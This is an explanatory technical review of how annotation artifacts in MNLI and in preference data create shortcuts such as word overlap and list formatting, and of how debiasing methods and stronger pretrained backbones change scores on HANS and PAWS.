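# How stronger pretrained models change shortcut reliance and the value of debiasing, from language inference to reward models

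## What shortcuts, backbones and reward models are

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that a model uses because it predicts the right label in the training data, though it is not what the task asks for. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may check only how many words the two share. A model that grades chatbot answers may favour the longer one. Such rules fail on data where the pattern breaks, but they go unnoticed when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Researchers have built tests to expose shortcuts and training methods, called debiasing, to remove them. Meanwhile, the pretrained models that most language systems start from have grown from about a hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to tens of billions and more, and some shortcuts have weakened without any debiasing. Around 2019, researchers in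 language inference began to ask whether stronger pretrained models make debiasing unnecessary. The same question has since come up for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training.

### Language inference and its artifacts

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because there may or may not be a stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch".

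Most of the inference models in this literature were trained on MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how it was made. Crowdworkers read premises from ten kinds of English text, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction, and wrote three new sentences for each: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The 387 crowdworkers averaged more than a thousand pairs each.

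People who write that many sentences fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced several of these habits in MNLI and in SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are image captions. The dog example above comes from SNLI's instructions to its workers, who seem to have copied it by writing "animal" for "dog" and adding purposes, as the example does with the stick. The easy way to write a contradiction was to negate something. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". As a result, words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

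An artifact is a regularity of this sort that comes from how people collected the dataset. Artifacts make shortcuts effective during training. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 MNLI pairs in a training split combine one of those four negation words with the label entailment. Ruling out entailment whenever "never" appears therefore causes almost no training errors.

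To test how much such clues reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Nobody can judge an inference without its premise, so the accuracy above that baseline must come from how the workers phrased their sentences. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models.

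Word overlap is a different kind of artifact because it involves the relation between the two sentences. The quickest way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that the MNLI training set has 2,158 such pairs labeled entailment and 261 with another label. Predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise is therefore right for about 89% of these MNLI pairs.

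The 261 exceptions are counterexamples, training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. They are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap shortcut.

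### Backbones and fine-tuning

Nearly all inference models are built on a backbone, a network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for the models discussed here. During pretraining, it picked 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. It also trained the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the source document. Neither task needs human labels, so the network could be trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

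Fine-tuning turns the backbone into a classifier. Premise and hypothesis go in as one sequence with a special marker at the front, and the network produces a vector C at the position of that marker. A new matrix W, with one row per label, converts C into three scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss on an example is

loss = −log (probability of the correct label), with probabilities = softmax(C·Wᵀ).

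Ordinary fine-tuning, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or vanilla fine-tuning, lowers the average of this loss over the training set. It updates all the parameters, but only W is new. In the smaller BERT model the vector C has 768 entries, so three labels need 3 × 768 = 2,304 new parameters, compared with the 110 million that pretraining has already set. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data, which takes hours on one graphics processor. The features available to a fine-tuned classifier therefore depend heavily on its backbone, while the labelled data determine which of those features help lower the loss. Minimising an average loss creates little pressure to abandon a rule that is right nine times out of ten.

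Four backbones recur in the inference research: the two sizes of BERT and two RoBERTa models. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed how they trained it.

| Backbone | Layers | Length of C | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 million | about 16 GB |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | about 16 GB |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 768 | about 125 million | about 160 GB |
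| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million | about 160 GB |

RoBERTa has slightly more parameters than BERT because its vocabulary is larger. The base and large versions of each model differ in network size but are pretrained on the same text. Moving from BERT to RoBERTa changes the pretraining, with little change in size. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned both sizes of both models and used the RoBERTa models to study the effect of more pretraining text.

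The extra text explains only part of RoBERTa's improvement over BERT. Liu and colleagues also trained for longer, used batches about thirty times as large, chose new masks each time a text was repeated, and dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive. Their large model, trained with this recipe on the original 16 GB of text, reached 89.0% accuracy on MNLI, against 86.6% for BERT-large. Ten times the text raised accuracy to 89.3%, and five times as many training steps on top of that raised it to 90.2%. So 2.4 of the 3.6 points gained on MNLI came without the extra text. "Better pretrained", when applied to RoBERTa, refers to all of these changes together.

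### HANS, a test for the overlap shortcut

MNLI's test set has the same artifacts as its training set, so accuracy on it cannot show whether a model uses the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for this. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the shortcut always predicts "entailment". HANS covers three versions of the shortcut, and in each pair below that prediction is wrong.

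| Heuristic | What a model following it accepts | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

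The rules are nested, because a grammatical unit is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run is also a case of overlap. To keep each rule's results separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no example for a broader rule also fell under a narrower one.

They generated the sentences from templates. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it does not, then filled each with 1,000 sets of words, giving 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The nouns are plausible subjects and objects for the verbs, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd. Each verb also occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns the test needs, so a failure is hard to blame on unfamiliar vocabulary.

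HANS has only two labels because the distinction between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. A model fine-tuned on MNLI still predicts one of MNLI's three labels, so the scoring counts both neutral and contradiction as "not entailed".

A score of 50% on HANS shows no ability. Random guessing would score 50%, and so would a model that always follows the overlap rule, since it would get all 15,000 entailed pairs right and all 15,000 others wrong. More often, models score just above 50%. For example, a model that is right on 98% of the entailed pairs and 10% of the non-entailed ones scores (98 + 10) / 2 = 54%, because the halves are equal in size. That is 16,200 correct answers out of 30,000. Such a model follows the shortcut very consistently and is wrong on nine out of ten pairs where the shortcut misleads, though its overall score makes it look slightly better than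 guessing. BERT-base had similar results in its first HANS test in 2019.

A model that uses no overlap rule can also get the same average, by being right on 54% of each half. Where a paper reports accuracy on the non-entailed half separately, that figure is more informative than the average. If accuracy on the entailed half stays the same, a one-point change in the average means a two-point change on the non-entailed half.

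People find the sentences harder than ordinary inference examples. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, at 75% and 77%, so an overlap rule does not seem to explain their mistakes.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or an AI system has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use its scores to train another language model by reinforcement learning, or to choose among several responses that model has written. A flaw in the reward model can therefore affect how the other model behaves.

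The standard way to learn scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in full. It gives each response a score r and takes the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 to be σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

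loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response).

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities or losses, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

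A reward model is close to an inference classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its training as logistic regression on reward differences, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls it a discriminative classification model. It is also built in nearly the same way. The prompt and response go into a pretrained language model, and a small new layer turns the vector at the last token into one number. The backbones are far larger, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, roughly two hundred times as many as RoBERTa-large, and was already trained to follow instructions before any training on the preference data. Some newer reward models write a critique first and derive a score from it, so they are less like classifiers.

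Preference data have artifacts too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, that response won 65.5% of the time. Only these pairs can teach a reward model to prefer lists, because a feature can lower the Bradley–Terry loss only where the two responses differ on it. The pattern is weaker than word overlap in MNLI, with a far larger share of counterexamples.

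A reward model's preference for a feature such as lists is also harder to call a mistake. Whether the doctor paid the actor is not a matter of taste, but readers may have good reasons to prefer a list. To show that a reward model uses a shortcut, one has to show that it favours the feature more than people do, or favours it where it adds nothing.

### Two questions

For any shortcut, we can ask whether a model with a better backbone uses it less after ordinary fine-tuning and, if so, whether debiasing then adds less. Targeted debiasing changes the data, the loss or the network's internal activations to remove reliance on a named artifact. A common method, product of experts, trains the main model together with a second model that uses only the shortcut.

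If stronger backbones rely less on shortcuts, debiasing probably helps them less, because no method can add more than the headroom, the distance between the score under ordinary fine-tuning and a perfect score. A model that scores 54% on HANS has 46 points of headroom, while one that scored 90% would have only 10. But a small gain can also mean that the method works badly on the new backbone, so the scores with and without debiasing are both needed to tell these cases apart. A reward model's backbone may also bring preferences of its own from pretraining and instruction tuning, and removing artifacts from the preference data would not necessarily change those.

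## 2019: BERT fails a shortcut test and debiasing raises its score

McCoy and colleagues ran HANS on four models that they had trained on MNLI. They picked three older designs because each represents a sentence in a different way. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between premise and hypothesis and ignores word order. ESIM uses a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word after another. SPINN combines phrases along the sentence's parse tree. The fourth model was BERT-base, then among the best on MNLI. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

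| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On the entailed half of HANS, where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer, all four models did very well. On the other half, BERT was right 12% of the time and the older models between 1% and 6%. Overall, BERT scored about 55% and the others 50 or 51%.

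BERT's few successes varied by sentence structure. It rejected 39% of the false conclusions drawn from conjunctions, such as "The presidents saw the tourists" after "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists". But it accepted every false conclusion that swapped the subject and object, such as "The lawyer called the judge" after "The judge called the lawyer".

BERT probably knew enough grammar to handle these pairs. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained network does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to MNLI, whose examples do little to show that this distinction matters for inference. To check, they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly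 changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

Since the added pairs came from the same templates as the test, BERT could have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT got 93% on one kind of non-entailed relative clause that it had not seen in training, but 0% on entailed passives. This was probably because the passives left in the training data were all non-entailed, so BERT learned to label any passive as non-entailed.

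BERT still did better than the other three models. McCoy and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out the greater amount of data as the reason. BERT had a different architecture from the others, but it was also the only one with large-scale pretraining before training on MNLI, so the paper had no comparison that could separate the two explanations.

### How far to trust one score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting values of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. The models' scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI, but from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS and from 0% to 66% on the pairs with subject and object swapped. They think this is probably because training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well,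 and nothing in the data favours the ones that are sensitive to syntax.

Non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point spread on them can move the overall score by about 8 points, more than most debiasing methods of the time gained. A gain on HANS therefore means little unless it is averaged over several runs.

The BERT model in the first HANS paper scored 16% on these pairs, but two of the debiasing papers discussed below report averages of 49% for ordinary fine-tuning, one over eight runs and the other over four. Averages so close to the top of the range suggest that training code or settings affect the score, as well as luck. Comparing each debiased model with the baseline in its own paper is therefore safer than comparing it with scores from other papers.

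### Reweighting and product of experts

Adding HANS-like pairs requires somebody to write them, so several groups in 2019 looked for ways to train on MNLI unchanged. They first trained a bias model, a simple classifier that sees little except the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives its bias model five features, including whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise and what share of them do. The bias model's probabilities show how well the shortcut alone predicts the label of each training pair, and they can be used to change the main model's training in two ways.

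Reweighting multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

weight = 1 − (bias model's probability for the true label).

An example's weight is close to 0 if the shortcut gives the right answer with high confidence, and close to 1 if the example is a counterexample to the shortcut. Training is otherwise unchanged.

Product of experts (PoE) combines the two models' predictions before computing the loss. With p for the main model's probabilities and b for the bias model's, the combined probabilities are

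softmax(log p + log b).

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The loss is the −log of the combined probability of the true label. Training adjusts the main model to lower this loss, and Clark and colleagues keep the bias model fixed. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone. He, Zha and Wang (2019) proposed the same combination at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and described it as fitting whatever the bias model leaves unexplained.

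Suppose, for example, that the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3. The premise contains all the hypothesis's words, so the bias model gives entailment 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling gives 0.9 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other labels.

An example's effect on the main model depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the model's scores change. For the true label's score before the softmax (its logit), the gradient has size 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. PoE uses the combined probability, so the gradient is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 if the true label is entailment and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 if it is neutral, which makes the pair a counterexample. Without the bias model, it would be 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 in both cases. Reweighting multiplies that 0.67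 by 0.10 if the label is entailment and by 0.95 if it is neutral.

| Main model's probability for the true label | True label | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reweighting | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | entailment | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | neutral | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | neutral | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.51 |

At the start of training, both methods make the counterexample count 9.5 times as much as the pair that fits the shortcut, but they differ later. In the last row, the main model already gives neutral, the right label, a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. Under ordinary fine-tuning and reweighting, this example now changes the model little. Under PoE, the bias model still favours entailment, so the combined probability of neutral is only 0.49, and the main model has to become more certain of neutral to outweigh it.

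As He and colleagues show, a model trained with PoE learns nothing from an example that the bias model gets right with certainty. PoE is the same as ordinary fine-tuning when the bias model gives every label equal probability.

Clark and colleagues exposed a weakness in each method by planting artificial hints in MNLI. In one version, a token at the start of the hypothesis almost never matched the true label, so it ruled out one label but didn't help choose between the other two. The bias model then gave the true label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example. This made all the weights about equal, so reweighting raised accuracy on data with random tokens only from 68.1% to 70.4%. PoE reached 77.3% because multiplying probabilities can use the information that one label is unlikely.

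PoE assumes that once the label is known, the shortcut features carry no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed whether the first was a reliable hint. Where the hint was unreliable, the PoE model learned to cancel out the bias model's expected mistake. At test time, without the bias model, it gave the hinted label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% an unbiased model would have given it.

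Their remedy, the learned mixin, multiplies log b by a factor that the main model computes for each example, so the main model can switch the bias model off. It may do this on every example and learn the shortcut after all. A penalty discourages this, but Clark and colleagues had to tune its strength on the test set.

### The first gains on HANS

Clark and colleagues tried these methods on BERT-base and on an ESIM-like recurrent model without BERT-style pretraining. The scores below are averages over eight runs.

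| Model | Training | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | ordinary | 98.3 | 2.9 | 50.58 | 78.73 |
| Recurrent | reweighting | 77.2 | 28.5 | 52.85 | 77.03 |
| Recurrent | PoE | 75.2 | 32.2 | 53.69 | 76.63 |
| BERT-base | ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| BERT-base | reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| BERT-base | PoE | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.92 | 82.97 |

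BERT gained 6.8 points on HANS from reweighting and 5.5 from product of experts (PoE). The recurrent model gained only 2.3 and 3.1, and lost more accuracy on MNLI. Debiasing therefore initially helped the stronger model more, even though that model had less room to improve.

The scores on the two halves of HANS suggest why. Debiasing can weaken a shortcut, but the model still needs something better to replace it with. PoE raised the recurrent model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 29 points and lowered it on entailed pairs by 23. A model that merely answers "entailment" less often, whatever the sentences mean, loses on one half what it gains on the other and stays at 50% overall. Most of the recurrent model's change was of this kind. With reweighting, BERT gained 34 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 21 on entailed pairs, so it was partly distinguishing between the two.

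The HANS average can hide an overcorrection. After PoE training, BERT accepted only 54% of the entailed lexical-overlap pairs, down from 96%. When trained with the learned mixin without its penalty, BERT still accepted 96% of them and lost no accuracy on MNLI, but its HANS score rose only to 64.00.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the bias model and the main model at the same time. Besides PoE they tested the debiased focal loss, which raises the reweighting factor to a power:

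loss = −(1 − bias model's probability for the true label)^γ × log(main model's probability for the true label).

With γ = 1, this is reweighting. They used γ = 2, which changes the weights in the worked case above from 0.10 and 0.95 to 0.01 and 0.90, a far sharper contrast. On BERT, this raised the HANS score from 61.88 to 69.26, or 7.4 points, averaged over four runs, while PoE raised it by 4.4 points. MNLI accuracy fell by 0.6 points with γ = 2 and 0.3 points with PoE.

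These gains were specific to the artifact that the bias model captured. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with PoE using a bias model that was given only the hypothesis and so learned cues such as negation words. BERT then scored 60.43 on HANS, slightly below the baseline. Combining the two bias models helped against both artifacts.

On tests of hypothesis artifacts, the weaker model gained more from debiasing. These tests used the "hard" part of SNLI and MNLI, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. On hard SNLI, PoE raised BERT from 80.5% to 82.2% and InferSent, a recurrent model, from 68.9% to 73.7%. On hard MNLI, BERT gained 1.7 points and InferSent 2.6, though each model's errors fell by only 6 or 7%. So even in 2019 a better backbone did not always gain more from debiasing, although it did on HANS, where the recurrent model had almost no ability to build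 on.

### Letting a small model find the shortcut

All these methods need someone to know the shortcut in advance and design a bias model for it. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. They fine-tuned a 4-million-parameter version of BERT on MNLI and used it as the bias model, assuming that such a small network would learn mostly shortcuts.

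The results supported the assumption. The small model reached 67% on MNLI, but on HANS it accepted 99.8% of the entailed pairs and rejected only 0.4% of the others. Sanh and colleagues also categorized 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared many words. The model had learned both of the artifacts that researchers had identified by hand, without being told about them.

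PoE training with this small model gave BERT-base the following results, averaged over six runs. The last row shows the results of adding the ordinary loss, weighted by 0.3, to the PoE loss.

| Training | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 98.1 | 26.7 | 84.5 |
| PoE | 81.1 | 56.4 | 81.4 |
| PoE + ordinary loss | 94.5 | 41.4 | 83.3 |

PoE doubled accuracy on the non-entailed pairs but lowered MNLI accuracy by 3 points, a larger drop than in the papers with hand-built bias models. Besides shortcuts, a small network learns some valid patterns of inference, and PoE trains the main model to rely less on both.

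The damage grows with the size of the bias model. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model learned little more than to predict a different label from the bias model. It got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI.

### The case for an explicit remedy

These results led researchers to treat debiasing as necessary for pretrained models. He et al. argued that, in general, if the link between a shortcut and the label changes between training and use, a model cannot do well on the new data without additional information. Their method gets this information from people who know the artifact. Karimi Mahabadi et al. called it crucial to reduce reliance on biases during training, since unbiased datasets are expensive to collect. Sanh et al. noted that large pretrained models had become better at handling unfamiliar data,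 but still considered such data a challenge in practice.

The case for debiasing BERT fine-tuned on MNLI was strong. Three groups found that it scored about 62% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning and that changing the loss added several points. But BERT was the strongest backbone in all of these papers, so they could not show that better pretrained models would also need debiasing. He and colleagues' argument also does not specify where the additional information comes from. It could come from pretraining, and RoBERTa models without any debiasing soon scored higher on HANS than BERT.

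## 2020 to 2021: larger and better-pretrained encoders score higher without debiasing

Tu and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to five models: both sizes of BERT, both sizes of RoBERTa, and a copy of BERT-base that started from random weights. They trained each on MNLI for up to 20 epochs (passes over the data) and kept the version with the best MNLI accuracy. They repeated this with five random seeds, which set the new layer's starting values and the order of the examples.

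They also trained the models to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), have their own overlap artifact, because questions in them made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases. PAWS tests for this shortcut with 677 pairs, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The table gives average accuracies in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

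| Backbone | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 (0.2) | 83.0 | 40.6 (1.9) |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 (3.4) | 90.8 | 36.1 (0.8) |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 (0.6) | 91.3 | 40.1 (1.8) |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 (0.9) | 91.5 | 42.6 (1.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 (1.6) | 89.0 | 39.5 (4.8) |

Without pretraining, BERT scored no better on HANS than a model that always answers "entailment". RoBERTa-large reached 77.1% without debiasing. The best of the 2019 debiasing methods that changed the loss had raised BERT-base to about 69%, but somewhat reduced its MNLI accuracy. Better-pretrained encoders improved on both HANS and MNLI.

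Part of the rise comes from longer training. BERT-base scored about 54% in the original HANS paper and 62.5% here. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, the usual length of fine-tuning, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth epoch.

The gains were also uneven. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the lexical-overlap third of HANS, 70.0% on the constituent third and 63.9% on the subsequence third. Each score is 11 to 13 points above BERT-base's, but RoBERTa-base made about half as many errors as BERT-base on lexical overlap and only about a quarter fewer on the other two.

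### PAWS scores barely move

On PAWS, the four pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, and BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) report in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* that 28% of the pairs in the same test are true paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 72%, higher than all five models.

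They also scored paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately. After six epochs of training on QQP, RoBERTa-large recognised 95% of the paraphrases but rejected only 24% of the non-paraphrases, only slightly more than RoBERTa-base at 22%. ELECTRA-large, which has a different pretraining task, was the best model they tried and rejected 42%.

PAWS sentences are harder to analyse than those in HANS. Tu and colleagues found that PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more deeply nested grammar. They attribute the different results to the counterexamples in the training data, which the next section covers. Whatever the cause, a backbone that relies less on word overlap in one task may still rely on it heavily in another.

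### Small models gain nothing on HANS

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, added smaller models to the comparison: four compact versions of BERT and two sizes of ALBERT, an encoder that uses the same weights in every layer. They fine-tuned all the models with two training programs, the standard one from the Hugging Face model library and one of their own. The Hugging Face results are averages over 3 runs, and those from their own program are averages over 3 to 16.

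| Backbone | Parameters | MNLI, Hugging Face trainer | HANS, Hugging Face trainer | HANS, own trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.48 | 50.00 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.30 | 50.97 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.48 | 50.39 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.64 | 51.02 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.74 | 53.98 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.90 | 72.04 | 77.8 |
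| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.06 | 66.60 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.08 | 70.64 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.46 | 73.11 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.30 | 79.95 | 82.05 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the number of parameters grows more than ninefold and MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points, but accuracy on HANS, which tests cases where the overlap shortcut fails, stays close to 50%.

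Above that size, scores rise. They jump between BERT-base and BERT-large with the Hugging Face trainer, but between BERT-medium and BERT-base with the other trainer. The threshold is therefore not a fixed number of parameters, and ALBERT-base passes it with 11 million. All the models that did clearly better than chance had an MNLI accuracy of at least 83%, but BERT-base shows that this accuracy is not sufficient.

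### How fragile the scores are

The two BERT-base scores on HANS, 53.98% and 69%, come from the same pretrained weights and training data. The two trainers scored nearly the same on MNLI, 83.74% and 84.0%. Bhargava and colleagues attribute the higher HANS score to the implementation, since the architecture was the same. They note that other groups had published HANS scores from 50.0% to 62.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) got 61.8% with cased BERT-base in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*.

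Results also vary between runs of the same training program. The 100 BERT-base runs by McCoy and colleagues scored from 5% to 55% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the subset of those pairs in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. The mean score across all six parts of HANS was about 57%.

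These runs may have ended in two kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether the loss stays low on a path between their weights. This produced essentially the same two groups as dividing the models by their scores on lexical overlap. If there are two kinds of solution, an average over a few runs depends heavily on how many of them fall into each group.

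The design of HANS makes the problem worse. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models with ten seeds and split the variance of its accuracy into two parts. With aᵢ equal to 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise, and n examples in total,

variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × [sum of the variances of all aᵢ + sum of the covariances of all pairs aᵢ, aⱼ].

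The covariances were the larger part of the score's variance, because the model's answers to similar sentences change together. HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 templates. If a model changes its answer to every pair from one template, its score moves by 3.3 points. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the score would be at most 0.3 points.

After adjusting for the number of test examples, Zhou and colleagues found that HANS scores varied 6.6 to 18.5 times as much as MNLI scores for six pretrained models. The ratio was about the same for RoBERTa-large as for BERT-base (10.3 and 11.0), so using a stronger model did not remove this instability. ESIM, an older recurrent model, had stable HANS scores, probably because it answers "entailment" nearly every time.

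A rough calculation shows how large a gain has to be. If two methods each have n runs with a standard deviation of s points, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s × √(2/n).

With five runs each and BERT-base's standard deviation of 3.4 points, the standard error of the difference between two mean scores is 2.2 points. A difference has to reach about 5 points to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold is about 3.6 points with eight runs each and about 5.9 with four.

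By this standard, the gains of 5.5 and 6.8 points that Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 over eight runs are probably real. The 7.4-point gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got from the debiased focal loss over four runs is probably real too, but their 4.4-point gain from product of experts could be chance. These judgments assume that both groups' runs varied as much as those of Tu and colleagues. They also apply only to comparisons within one training program, since changing the program moved BERT-base's score by 15 points.

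### Size, pretraining and shared parameters

The ranking of the backbones is more reliable than their exact scores. The next table shows how many points each change of backbone added on HANS.

| Change | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, Hugging Face trainer | Bhargava and colleagues, own trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to BERT-large | 8.9 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
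| BERT-base to RoBERTa-base | 11.6 | 19.1 | 8.7 |
| BERT-large to RoBERTa-large | 5.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 |

The first two rows show the effect of size, and the last two show the effect of pretraining. All twelve differences are positive, so size and better pretraining each help, but each adds less when the model already has the other. It is unclear which matters more, because BERT-large and RoBERTa-base score within 3 points of each other in all three sets of results, and neither scores higher in all three.

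These comparisons cannot show which part of RoBERTa's pretraining helped, since it combined more text with longer training and other changes. Samuel and colleagues varied some of these factors separately. They pretrained base-size models with an improved architecture on 100 million words, about a thirtieth of BERT's text, and fine-tuned them on MNLI. The model pretrained on Wikipedia and books, the same kinds of text as BERT's, scored 62.5% on HANS, and the one pretrained on the British National Corpus, a balanced collection of British English, scored 64.4%. BERT scored 61.8% in the same evaluation, so thirty times as much text brought no visible advantage, though the architectures differed.

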